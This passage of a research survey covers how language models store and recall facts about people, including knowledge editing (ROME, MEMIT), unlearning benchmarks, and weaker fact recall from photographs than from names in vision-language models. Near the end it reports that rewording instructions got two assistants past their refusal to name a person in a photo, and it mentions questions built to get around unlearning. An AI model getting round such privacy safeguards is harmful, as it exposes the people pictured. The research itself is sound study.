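| Company's founder | 7% | 0.81 |
| Country's capital | 30% | 0.48 |
| Country's official language | 58% | 0.43 |

A low rate can reflect missing knowledge rather than reliance on the prompt over memory. Some small models couldn't name any of the books' authors even without a conflict, which may also explain part of the correlation with size.

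Fame might make stored facts harder to override, but Fouilhé and colleagues tested this only for countries. Of the 31 models, 17 gave stored answers clearly more often for countries that appear often in text. The effect vanished in Qwen3-32B, the largest model tested. Perhaps a model trained on enough text stores even rare facts firmly.

The outcome also depends heavily on wording. In Qwen3-14B, switching from a question to a sentence beginning "Of course" changed how often the model gave its stored answer by 95 percentage points. A coherent passage supporting the false claim made every model more likely to accept it. In Pythia 2.8B, adding 128 tokens of irrelevant text about plant cells raised the share of answers taken from the prompt from 29% to 93%, but similar text often had the opposite effect in other model families.

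*Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) confirmed earlier findings that strengthening or weakening certain attention heads changes how often a model gives the stored fact instead of the false one in the prompt. But Fouilhé and colleagues cite a study in which heads that promoted one answer promoted the other after a slight change in the conflict, so there may be no fixed set of heads that promote the prompt's answer.

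Models can accept a false statement more easily than they can reason from it. A model may repeat a prompt's claim that Jordan plays tennis but still answer "a hoop" when asked what he aims at. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) found that models often relied only on stored knowledge when a question required them to combine it with a counterfactual premise. Simple fine-tuning often failed to teach them this skill and damaged facts they had stored.

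## Changing or removing what a language model knows about one person

A statement in the prompt can override what a model has stored about someone, but only while the model is using that prompt. To change the stored facts, researchers edit the model's weights. These edits also test how separately the model stores facts. If it kept each fact about a person as an independent entry, changing one would leave unrelated facts unchanged, and facts that follow from the changed one would need separate edits.

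### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, began by looking for the place where a model recalls a fact. Their method, causal tracing, is the noise-and-restore test that Choe and colleagues later applied to 17 models. In one example, GPT-2 XL completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". The researchers add noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", then restore one activation *h* saved from the normal run. Its effect is

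$$\text{IE}(h) = P_{\text{restored}}(o) - P_{\text{noised}}(o)$$

where *o* is the correct answer. If the noise cuts the probability of "Seattle" to 1% and restoring one vector brings it back to 40%, that vector has an effect of 39 percentage points.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 points. Restoring the layer 15 vector at the last token of the name recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Geva and colleagues later reached a similar conclusion using a different method.

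### Rewriting a fact with ROME

Meng's team then tried to rewrite facts at this spot. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats the second weight matrix of an MLP layer, *W*, as a memory that maps keys to values. The key *k* is the pattern of neuron activations at the last token of a name, and the value *Wk* is the vector the layer adds to the residual stream.

In one example, the researchers changed the profession of the physicist Pierre Curie to medicine. To get his key $k_*$, ROME averages the activations at the end of his name over 50 short random texts. An optimizer then searches for a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "medicine", with a penalty for changing how it completes "Pierre Curie is a". Finally, ROME changes the matrix to

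$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

where *C* records how keys vary in a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying the new matrix by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$.

The same formula shows what happens to everyone else. For a person with key $k'$, the layer's output changes by

$$(v_* - Wk_*)\,\frac{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k'}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

If the fraction is 0, the edit doesn't change this layer's output for that person. If it is 0.3, the output for that person shifts 30% as much as the output for Curie. The formula has no term for the question, so the layer writes the new value whenever it receives Curie's key, even if the question is about his wife. Only the choice of $v_*$ and the later layers can limit the change to his profession.

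The edited model wrote that Curie "was known for inventing the first vaccine". The edit didn't mention vaccines, so the model presumably drew on generic knowledge about medical researchers. It still wrongly placed another physicist, Robert Millikan, in astronomy, as it had before the edit. After the same edit with an older method, MEND, the model placed Millikan in medicine too.

Meng and colleagues compared the methods on thousands of false facts from their CounterFact dataset. The table gives the results for GPT-2 XL. MEND uses a second network to calculate the weight changes, and Dai and colleagues proposed the knowledge-neuron method.

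| Method | New answer beats old one | Same, with the prompt reworded | True answer still ahead for similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| MEND | 99.1% | 65.4% | 37.9% |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| ROME | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

By this measure, ROME can change a fact about one subject with little damage to facts about others. But its edits work only in one direction. Linking the Space Needle to a new city doesn't change the model's answer when the prompt starts with the city. This fits the evidence that models store a fact and its reverse separately.

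ROME's successor, MEMIT, spreads its changes over several layers and can insert thousands of facts at once. *MEMIT-Merge* (2025) reports that MEMIT's success rate stays fairly stable up to 10,000 facts, provided they concern different subjects. The rate drops sharply with only two facts about the same subject, and falls below 50% with ten. The key-value formula explains this drop. When a prompt begins with a name, the vector at the name can't depend on the question that follows, so all ten facts share one key, which can't have ten different values. In these layers, the model seems to use one key for each person rather than one for each fact.

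### Does tracing show where to edit?

Meng and colleagues chose the layer for ROME from average tracing results. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues checked whether tracing can also identify the best layer to edit for an individual fact. They took 652 facts that GPT-J could state correctly and edited each one at nine layers. If tracing shows where a fact is stored, edits should work best at the layers with the largest tracing effects.

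Larger tracing effects did not predict more successful edits. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

Hase and colleagues found that tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variation in editing success. With ROME, this could be because the method scored above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation to explain. But they got similar results with MEMIT and fine-tuning, and when the goal was to erase a fact instead of replacing it.

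One proposal is that information builds up over many layers, so a strong edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence of where the original fact was stored, or that it has been removed. The old answer may still be in the weights, with the new one overriding it.

Tracing helped identify the last token of the name as the best position to edit, but it seems less reliable for choosing a layer. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the wording of the prompt. *Moir* (2026), an editing method, still selects its layers by tracing, averaged over 100 prompts per model. An average may help find the right region of the network even if it can't locate any particular fact.

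### The ripple effect

In 2023, the footballer Lionel Messi left Paris Saint-Germain for Inter Miami. Suppose someone edits a model to reflect this. In the model's answers, the edit should also change his league from the French league to Major League Soccer and his country of residence from France to the United States, but leave his birthplace as Rosario, Argentina.

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) defines the ripple effect of an edit as the other facts a model must add, change or delete as a result. Some of these facts follow more strictly than others. For example, if an edit changes Messi's club, his league follows from the club, but his country of residence follows only from the general knowledge that players usually live near their club.

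The team built RippleEdits, a benchmark with 2,000 recent facts, 1,000 random ones and 1,000 about popular subjects. It has six kinds of test. The examples here come from an edit that gives the musician Prince a false sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

| Test | What the edited model should do |
|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Name Prince as Carminowe's sibling |
| Composition I | Use facts about Carminowe to give the profession of Prince's sibling |
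| Composition II | Name Carminowe as a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince |
| Subject aliasing | Give the same answer for "Prince Roger Nelson" |
| Preservation | Still name Tyka Nelson as a sibling |
| Relation specificity | Still name the same mother |

The researchers included an edit only if the model gave the new answer when asked directly. They also left out test questions that depended on facts the model couldn't produce before the edit, so those gaps can't explain the failures.

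The table compares MEND, ROME and MEMIT with a much simpler baseline that doesn't change the model's weights. The baseline puts a sentence such as "Imagine that Inter Miami would have been the team of Lionel Messi" before the question. Each score is an average over the three groups of facts.

| Test | MEND, GPT-2 | ROME, GPT-2 | MEMIT, GPT-2 | "Imagine that", GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | 39.1% | 26.5% | 29.0% | 44.4% |
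| Composition I | 17.0% | 37.9% | 35.3% | 89.8% |
| Composition II | 13.6% | 37.7% | 39.1% | 82.2% |
| Relation specificity | 34.4% | 37.6% | 39.1% | 85.6% |

Aliases caused few problems, with scores of at least 86.8% in every setting. Preservation is harder to judge because the benchmark has only about one preservation question for every two edits. The last column overstates the baseline's advantage because GPT-3 is far larger than GPT-2, but the baseline still beat ROME by 29 points on average when both used the same 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model.

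The edited models did badly on all four tests. If facts were independent entries, they would have done badly on the first three but almost perfectly on the fourth. After a ROME edit, GPT-2 correctly answered fewer than two in five questions about facts unrelated to the change.

Cohen and colleagues examined 200 failures of LLaMA after ROME edits. Only 20.5% of the answers were the old ones, which the model would give if the edit had left the related fact unchanged. In 45% of cases the model said something like "unknown", and the remaining answers were wrong or irrelevant.

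Popular subjects were especially difficult. In GPT-J, ROME scored 53.8% on logical generalization for random subjects but only 5.5% for popular ones, perhaps because so many other facts depend on a fact about a celebrity.

The success of "Imagine that" suggests that models can often work out the consequences of a new fact when it is in the text. *RIPPLECOT* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2024) added worked examples that break a question into steps. For example, if Ellie Kemper becomes a Croatian citizen, finding her head of state means first recalling her new citizenship and then Croatia's president. On one set of such multi-step questions, the 7-billion-parameter model Vicuna scored 87.3% with this method and 12.2% after ROME edits. With GPT-J on RippleEdits, however, the method scored 47.5%, slightly below MEMIT's 50.2%.

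### Newer editing methods

Methods that change the weights still do poorly on both parts of the problem. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested five of these methods on GPT-J using the RippleEdits benchmark.

| Method | Related facts that changed correctly | Facts that should have stayed but changed |
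|---|---|---|
| ROME | 60% | 66% |
| MEMIT | 58% | 66% |
| PMET | 59% | 66% |
| AlphaEdit | 67% | 71% |
| GLAME | 68% | 54% |

AlphaEdit did the most damage, although it was designed to prevent it. It allows only weight changes that have no effect on a large sample of other keys. This can't protect Messi's birthplace from an edit to his club if both facts use his key, because blocking every change at that key would also block the edit.

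Huang and colleagues found more damage where the facts to be preserved had similar keys. Their method plans the changes to a fact and its consequences together, and rejects edits that look too risky. It improved the benchmark's measures of propagation and preservation by at least 7%.

Newer models still have this problem. In a test of 100 edits about popular subjects, *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports relation specificity of only 41% to 65% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Diffusion models, which fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right, scored 51% to 73%. The comparison is rough because it covers only successful edits, which differed between models.

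Even the success rates for the edited fact may be too high. Many studies use teacher forcing, which supplies the correct earlier words of an answer while testing the next one. If the correct answer is "Inter Miami", a model that would have begun with "Paris" still gets credit for adding "Miami" after the test supplies "Inter". *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) found that every method did worse under free generation, where the model writes the whole answer itself, and that the weakest methods lost the most. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) makes the same criticism and treats free generation as the main test.

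### Predicting which facts will follow

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, suspected that an edit spreads to facts that depend on the same weights. They measured this with gradients. The gradient of an answer's probability lists how much a small change to each weight would raise that probability. For an edited fact *x* and a related fact *y*, with questions *q* and answers *a*, they calculated

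$$\text{GradSim}(x,y) = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta P(a_x \mid q_x),\ \nabla_\theta P(a_y \mid q_y)\big)$$

where θ stands for all the weights. In a model with only three weights, gradients of (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1) would have a similarity of 0.5, because the two facts share one of the two weights that each depends on.

The related fact was more consistent with the edit when the similarity was higher. The correlation reached 0.85 in tests of ROME and MEMIT on GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2. Part of this correlation may reflect the gap between two clusters in the data, which were probably successful and unsuccessful edits.

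After an edit changed Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship to Syria, models also wrongly completed "Leonardo is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The statement and its negation had very similar gradients, so changing one changed the other. When asked which language he speaks, a model might answer "Syria" instead of "Arabic", and the gradient for "Syria" was closer to that of the edited fact. In a bilingual model, edits made in one language mostly failed to carry over to the other, and the gradient similarity there was close to zero. An edit seems to spread through shared weights, whether or not the further changes follow logically.

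Qin and colleagues acknowledge that these are correlations. The measure also did not predict changes to facts that should have stayed the same.

Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, predicted such damage more accurately. Their measure compares the model's vectors for the two facts at the last token of each name, in a single middle layer, without using gradients. Across three models and five editing methods, its rank correlation with the size of the disturbance was 0.70 to 0.92, compared with 0.31 to 0.69 for gradient similarity. Baser and colleagues selected fact pairs with a wide range of disturbances, which makes high correlations easier to obtain. Still, the result agrees with the ROME formula, in which the side effects of an edit depend on how much the keys overlap.

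Facts with overlapping vectors can be unrelated. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2024) found in *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* that even the best editing method they tested severely affected 16.5% of unrelated facts. The damage also accumulates with repeated edits. A single ROME edit hardly changed how well the model predicted other facts, but after 50 edits its predictions were much worse.

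### Removing a fictitious author

Someone who invokes a legal right to be forgotten, such as the one in the European Union's data protection law, wants a company to delete every fact about them. Retraining a large model without the relevant documents would be very expensive, so unlearning methods try to change the finished model so that it behaves as if it had never seen those documents. *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models* (2026) treats unlearning a person as a large edit. To remove the actor Jackie Chan, a method has to suppress every fact about him, however someone phrases the question, and leave the model's other knowledge intact.

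To test whether a model behaves as if it had never been trained on information about a person, researchers need a comparable model that wasn't. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) created such models in *TOFU* using 200 fictitious authors, each with 20 questions and answers written by GPT-4. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and the smaller Phi-1.5 on all 200, then tried to remove what the models had learned about 2, 10 or 20 of them. They compared the results with copies fine-tuned without those authors.

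Their main measure is the truth ratio, which compares the probabilities of wrong and right answers:

$$R = \frac{\text{average of } P(\text{wrong answer})^{1/\text{length}}}{P(\text{reworded right answer})^{1/\text{length}}}$$

One question is about the main genre of the author Carmen Montenegro, which is historical fiction. If wrong answers, such as romance, score 0.1 on average and the right one scores 0.4, the ratio is 0.25, and the model evidently still favours the right answer. A statistical test then compares the unlearned model's ratios with those of a model that never saw the authors. A p-value below 0.05 means that the two sets of ratios differ significantly, so the removal has failed.

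The researchers tried four methods. Gradient ascent runs training backwards, making the right answers less likely. Two variants also train the model to keep its behaviour on the remaining authors, and the fourth method trains it to reply "I don't know". When only two authors had to be forgotten, the models stayed usable, but no method reached the test's threshold of 0.05. With more authors, some models passed the test but were useless for anything else, and some produced gibberish, including one that repeated the word "running" when asked about an author's plans.

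Maini and colleagues used a variant of gradient ascent to remove ten fictitious authors from Llama-2 and tracked what else the model lost. Its answers about the other fictitious authors got worse quickly and its answers about real authors more slowly, while its answers about general facts hardly got worse. The shared-properties hypothesis predicts this order. But the model had also learned all the fictitious authors together, in the same format, which could explain why its answers about the others declined most.

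Plain gradient ascent can damage much more than the model's knowledge of the targeted person. *Wisdom is Knowing What not to Say* (2025) used it to remove a single fictitious author. Accuracy on the other fictitious authors fell from 70% to 39%, and accuracy on general knowledge, including real authors, fell from 83% to 22%.

A later method, negative preference optimization (NPO), modifies the loss used in gradient ascent. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) reprints results in which NPO reached a p-value of 0.77 for two authors, well above the threshold. It also lowered the model's score for remaining usefulness, which runs from 0 to 1, by 0.17.

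### Removing a famous person

Jin, Cao and colleagues (*RWKU*, 2024) studied how to make a language model unlearn what it knows about 200 real people with very popular Wikipedia pages. Nobody can collect all the training documents that mention such a person, so the unlearning method is given only the person's name. The researchers had the model write its own texts about each person and used these for unlearning.

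They tested each model with more than 13,000 questions about the people it should forget and more than 11,000 about closely related people and works. After forgetting Stephen King, for example, a model should no longer be able to name the author of *The Shining*, but it should still be able to name the actor who played Jack Torrance in the film.

The table shows results for Llama 3 8B, averaged over 100 people. The researchers removed the model's knowledge of these people one person at a time. The scores range from 0 to 100 and measure how much of the correct answer appears in the model's reply.

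| Method | Filling in blanks | Ordinary questions | Questions designed to get around the removal | Related people and works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.9 | 76.4 | 77.7 | 90.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 39.1 | 31.6 | 46.7 | 79.0 |
| NPO | 33.4 | 21.0 | 24.8 | 72.6 |
| Training to refuse | 72.7 | 13.4 | 22.8 | 67.4 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 26.2 | 1.9 | 10.3 | 55.7 |

NPO removed most of the target's facts, but also about a fifth of what the model could say about related people and works. The model's score on a broad exam covering many subjects barely changed, from 65.7 to 64.8. Cai and colleagues found a similar pattern in CLIP, where recognition of other celebrities suffered more than recognition of objects. But NPO also harmed knowledge beyond topics related to the target, lowering the model's score on general trivia questions from 53.5 to 41.2.

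The last row shows that these scores are weak evidence of what the weights store. Instructing the model to act as if it had forgotten the person deleted nothing from the weights, yet it gave the lowest scores in the first three columns and lowered the score on related people and works by 35 points. Some of the apparent damage from other methods may likewise be excessive caution rather than lost knowledge.

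Training the model to refuse has a similar weakness. The model refused to answer most ordinary questions but could still fill in the blanks in sentences about the person. Changing the format of a question also brought back facts after gradient ascent. The model kept more than half of its original score on questions designed to get around that training.

Jin and colleagues also tried unlearning in only four neighbouring layers at a time. Unlearning in the early layers gave the best results and did not harm related knowledge. The researchers suggest that early layers may store more of the facts, or that unlearning there may distort the meaning of the name, in which case the facts would survive but the model could no longer recall them from the name. Reversing the Obama neuron in Qwen2.5-7B may block recall in the same way.

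Removing many people at once was even harder. With gradient ascent, the model began to collapse at 30 people, and NPO could not make the model forget the targets while preserving the rest.

### Forgotten or out of reach?

More recent work has mostly made the tests stricter. *RepSelect* (2026) removes ten of the famous people in *RWKU* together, then retrains the model on half of the passages about them to see whether the facts come back. *FAME* (2025) uses fictional actors and compares removing a whole person with removing single facts. This distinction matters because many methods meant to remove a person remove little more than the examples they train on, according to research cited in *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026).

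Famous people and fictitious authors are both poor stand-ins for a private individual. Maini and colleagues expect someone who appears in only a few documents to be easier to remove than a former president, and they designed their fictitious authors to imitate the more obscure person. But they trained their models on these authors in a short final stage, with five passes over 20 questions about each one. Most private individuals leave a much fainter trace, and none of these experiments tests whether it could be removed cleanly.

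Models that also process images can reveal facts about a person in response to a picture as well as text. *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* (2026) tested existing methods for removing information about people on three versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL. The methods removed some of the information about each person but not all of it. Even with the method that best separated the people to forget from the people to keep, the model scored 76% on one test of whether it could still identify the forgotten people. Blocking one question about a person leaves the associations that let the model identify them from other evidence, such as a photograph.

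## Recognising a person in a photograph and recalling facts about them

A chat model that can name Robin Williams's wife when asked about him by name may fail to do so when given his photograph instead. Sometimes this is because it doesn't recognize him. But models also fail to recall facts about people they do recognize, even when they can recall those facts from the person's name, so a face evidently gives them poorer access to stored facts than a name does.

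### From pixels to the language model

Most chat models that accept pictures, known as vision-language models, join two networks. An image encoder such as CLIP turns the picture into a set of vectors. An adapter converts these into vectors of the size the language model takes as input, and the language model processes them alongside the tokens of the question. Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models*, write the conversion as

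$$H_v = W\,g(X_v)$$

where $X_v$ is the picture, *g* the encoder and *W* the adapter. The result $H_v$ is a series of visual tokens.

A photograph takes up many more tokens than a name. According to *Vision*, Anthropic's current developer guide, Claude divides an image into blocks of 28 by 28 pixels, each one visual token. An image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels therefore needs 36 × 36 = 1,296 tokens.

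These tokens don't have to resemble words. In *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) studied an extreme case, in which the language model (GPT-J) had learned only from text and the image encoder only from pictures. A single linear layer, trained on captioned images, connected the two. The vocabulary tokens closest to this layer's output described the picture no better than those closest to random vectors.

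The translation into words happened inside GPT-J, mostly in layers 5 to 10 of 28. Neurons there responded to part of a picture, such as a horse, and wrote related words to the residual stream. Ablating up to 6,400 of the most influential neurons reduced the probability of the caption's first noun by 80% on average, while ablating the same number of random neurons hardly changed it.

A model may recognise a person in a photograph too late to recall facts about them. If it needs its early layers to work out that a face belongs to Robin Williams, it may identify him only after the layers that would have retrieved his wife's name. The same problem can occur when a prompt refers to John Lennon only as the performer of "Imagine".

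### The same question, with a name and with a picture

Cohen's team built a dataset called PopVQA to measure the difference. It has 15,395 pictures of popular entities, of which 63.6% are celebrities, 18% landmarks, 14.6% paintings and 3.8% brand logos. They first asked each model to name the subject of a picture. If it could, they asked factual questions about the subject in two forms, one using the subject's name ("Who is the spouse of Robin Williams?") and one referring to the picture ("Who is the spouse of the subject of this image?").

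The table shows the results for celebrities. LLaVA is a family of open models with the simple design described above. The two LLaVA-MORE models differ only in their image encoder, which is either CLIP or the similar SigLIP.

| Model | Celebrities it could name | Correct, given the name | Correct, given the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 294 | 54.3% | 34.2% |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B, CLIP | 128 | 37.9% | 27.8% |
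| LLaVA-MORE-8B, SigLIP | 136 | 45.4% | 30.1% |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 415 | 74.2% | 56.4% |
| Qwen2-VL | 1,240 | 54.4% | 41.8% |

Every model did 10 to 20 percentage points worse with the picture. When asked for a spouse, parent or child, the models often named the person in the picture instead, as if they had recognised the person but not recalled the relative.

Averages over all kinds of entity can hide how difficult people are for a model. Qwen2-VL lost only 4 points across the whole dataset but 12.5 on celebrities. It lost 1.5 on landmarks and did 17 points better on paintings when it could see them. A painting gives clues that help a model guess. Photographs of people can also give clues, such as a French team shirt that suggests a player speaks French, so the real gap for people may be somewhat larger than the table shows.

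Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues (2025), in *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?*, found a much larger gap, with 84.7% of answers correct from the name and 42.05% from the picture. Their entities were everyday objects, foods, landmarks and handwritten digits, so the problem isn't specific to faces. Models had trouble even with "the digit in the image + 17". But the researchers kept only questions that the model could answer when given both the name and the picture, which raises the score for names and makes the gap hard to compare with the one for celebrities.

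### Does recognition come too late?

Cohen and colleagues looked for the layers in which LLaVA-1.5-7B uses a person's identity. They ran the model on two pictures, for example one of LeBron James and one of the Spotify logo, and asked it to name the subject. At a chosen layer, they replaced all the vectors at James's visual tokens with those from the Spotify run. The model always answered "Spotify" when they made the swap at any layer up to 14 of 32, but usually answered "LeBron James" when they made it from about layer 20 onward. The identity therefore reaches the rest of the prompt mainly between these layers, well after a text model would have started looking up facts.

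In another test, the researchers blocked information from the picture from reaching the question and answer tokens in the early layers, adding one more layer each time. With the first few layers blocked, the model could still name Donald Trump. With more blocked, it described him as a man in a suit at a microphone, perhaps a politician, and eventually as a farmer in a field. It described LeBron James as a man in a yellow shirt who "appears to be a basketball player". In these two examples, the model lost person-specific knowledge before generic knowledge, though it named James again at one later setting.

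*Too Late to Recall* compared 14 vision-language models with their text-only versions and proposed that late recognition explains the gap in factual recall. It found that three LLaVA models relied only on the later of the two sites where text models recall facts. Google's Gemma 3 12B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-7B used both sites, whether they received a name or a picture, and had little or no gap.

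To test the explanation, the researchers took questions that a LLaVA model got wrong from the picture but its original language model got right from the name. They copied the outputs of the language model's early MLP layers into the LLaVA run. This corrected 35% of the answers on average, compared with 16% when they copied the same outputs to random positions. The early layers seem to supply something missing, but the 35% figure comes from the best-performing of several ranges of layers they tried, so it may overstate the effect.

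As a simpler remedy for late recognition, the team copied the vectors at the visual tokens from later layers back into earlier ones, so that the lookup layers could process a picture the model had already recognized. This corrected only 13% of the answers, so timing is unlikely to be the whole problem. Perhaps the vectors for a recognized face still differ too much from those for a name.

PopVQA gives another reason to doubt that late recognition caused the gap. In the LLaVA-MORE models, some entities were recognizable almost immediately. When Cohen and colleagues froze the visual tokens at their initial values until layer 20, the SigLIP version could still name almost half of the entities it normally recognized. If late recognition were the cause, the gap should have been smaller for entities that the model recognized early.

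| Model and time of recognition | Correct, given the name | Correct, given the picture | Picture score as a share of name score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP version, early | 44.2% | 26.0% | 59% |
| CLIP version, late | 34.7% | 19.2% | 55% |
| SigLIP version, early | 41.7% | 23.4% | 56% |
| SigLIP version, late | 33.8% | 16.8% | 50% |

In percentage points, the gap was slightly *larger* for entities recognized early, and Cohen and colleagues conclude that the models don't take advantage of early recognition. The last column fits the explanation better, because the models kept a little more of their knowledge when recognition came early. Both differences are small.

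The two studies are compatible if an identity is present at the visual tokens before the model can use it to answer the question. *Too Late to Recall* used probes on the activations at the question's tokens, not the picture's. The probes identified the picture's subject poorly in LLaVA's early layers but well in all layers of Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-VL. However, the pictures in this test showed things from 50 ImageNet classes, not individual people.

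### Naming the person first

If the name gives better access to the facts, a model should answer better after writing the name down. *Too Late to Recall* tested this by prompting models to describe the picture, identify its subject, summarize facts about the subject and then answer. For comparison, the text-only versions also reasoned before answering, starting from the name.

| Model | Name | Picture | Name, with reasoning | Picture, with reasoning |
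|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30% | 19% | 35% | 18% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44% | 28% | 45% | 37% |
| Pixtral 12B | 41% | 36% | 45% | 48% |
| Pixtral Large | 68% | 56% | 72% | 71% |

Both of Mistral's Pixtral models closed the gap, LLaVA-1.5-13B closed about half of it, and the smallest model didn't benefit. Once a model has written "Robin Williams", it no longer has to recognise him in the photograph, and its early layers can process the name as they would in any text.

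*Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (2026) tests why a model gets questions wrong about an entity it recognized in a picture. It asks the questions again with the entity's name included and the picture still in place. If the model now answers correctly, it had the fact but couldn't retrieve it from the picture.

More training on pictures also seems to help. Qwen2.5-VL, which was trained on over 4 trillion tokens of mixed data, had a gap of only 2 points at 7 billion parameters, and the 72-billion version did better with pictures than with names. But a strong model can still have a large gap. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports drops of about 8 to 28 points on questions about cultural concepts, the largest of them for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The questions weren't about people, and part of the drop may come from models failing to recognize the concept.

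### Assistants that decline to name people

Many commercial assistants won't identify a person from a photograph, whether or not they can. Anthropic's guide to current models, including Claude Fable 5.2, tells developers that Claude refuses to name people in images. AWS's *Image understanding limitations* gives the same rule for the Amazon Nova models. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* bans real-time biometric identification in public spaces and facial recognition databases without people's consent. Those bans are narrower than a rule against naming anyone in a picture, but OpenAI has also trained models to refuse to name people.

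The practice of refusing to identify people in photographs goes back to the first widely used models that could interpret images. In 2023, Biometric Update reported that OpenAI's policy researcher Sandhini Agarwal had said GPT-4 could identify public figures, such as people with a Wikipedia page. OpenAI then tested the model on photographs of celebrities, members of Congress and its own employees, and found that it could make the model refuse to identify them more than 98% of the time. In its *GPTV System Card*, OpenAI also said it hoped to one day let blind people use the model to identify others. Google's Bard refused to discuss pictures of people at all, according to The Decoder.

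In 2024, Anthropic instructed Claude to respond as if it were "completely face blind", but allowed it to discuss a person whose name the user supplied (quoted in Willison, 2024). An assistant with this rule would answer a question about Robin Williams's wife if given his name, but decline if given only his photograph. A test would therefore show much better performance with names than with photographs, even if the model had no trouble connecting the two.

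The blogger Max Woolf (minimaxir, 2025) gave six models a photograph of Barack Obama. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and models from Meta, Mistral and Alibaba named him. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 declined, and Claude Sonnet 4 described the scene without naming anyone. Both named Obama after Woolf changed the instructions. The test used only four pictures, but even one such case shows that a model's refusal to name someone doesn't prove it can't recognize them.

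The same test shows that a model may name someone correctly without relying on their face. One picture was a poster for a new *Fantastic Four* film, too recent to be in the models' training data. Gemini named all four actors correctly, but Llama 4 Scout listed actors from an earlier film in the series, apparently using the title and costumes.

Refusal rates differ between developers. *MultiPriv* (2025), a benchmark of privacy risks, found high rates for GPT-4o and GPT-5, intermediate rates for Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and mostly low rates for open models. Refusals make a single accuracy figure hard to interpret. If a model refuses to name 900 of 1,000 people and correctly names 80 of the other 100, its accuracy is 8% if refusals count as errors and 80% if they are excluded. Neither figure measures how many of the 1,000 people the model could recognize. *PriCBMs* (2026), which tests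 whether models can spot private information in images, therefore reports refusals separately and omits accuracy when a model refuses more than 90% of the time.

Refusals can also affect which pictures end up in a test. *Too Late to Recall* used GPT-4.1 to identify the main entity in each candidate picture, and kept the picture only if the answer matched its Wikipedia title. If GPT-4.1 declined to name people, as it did for Woolf, the benchmark contains few faces. The paper's finding that Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-VL have almost no gap might then not hold for people. Qwen2-VL, an earlier model in the same series as Qwen2.5-VL, had a gap three times as large for celebrities as for PopVQA overall.

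### One representation or two?

CLIP's person neurons respond to both a person's face and a picture of their written name, so the two can share a representation inside an image encoder. But this shared representation doesn't connect the face to facts about the person, which are in the language model.

Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLMs Need Words*, tested how much a vision-language model depends on names in a task that doesn't require them. Given one face, the model had to find the same person among four others. Some faces belonged to celebrities it could name, and the rest to people who don't exist. All were East Asian men, so the model couldn't use sex or ethnicity to find the match, and the same image generator produced the different views of each person.

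Qwen3-VL 2B found the right celebrity 77% of the time but the right stranger only 41% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. Comparing the model's internal vectors for the faces directly gave the right match 97% of the time for celebrities and 71% for strangers. The model evidently had much more information about the strangers' faces than it used in its answers. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the answers were right 84% of the time for celebrities and 66% for strangers, and the vector comparison was right 93% and 74% of the time.

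Shahgir and colleagues argue that models turn pictures into words when they can and compare the words. In a parallel test with invented shapes, teaching the model arbitrary names for the shapes made it much better at matching them. Training it directly on matching worked even better and made it depend less on names, so the reliance on words comes from training rather than the model's design. Names can't fully explain why models match celebrities better than strangers, because the models' internal vectors also separated celebrities better than they separated strangers.

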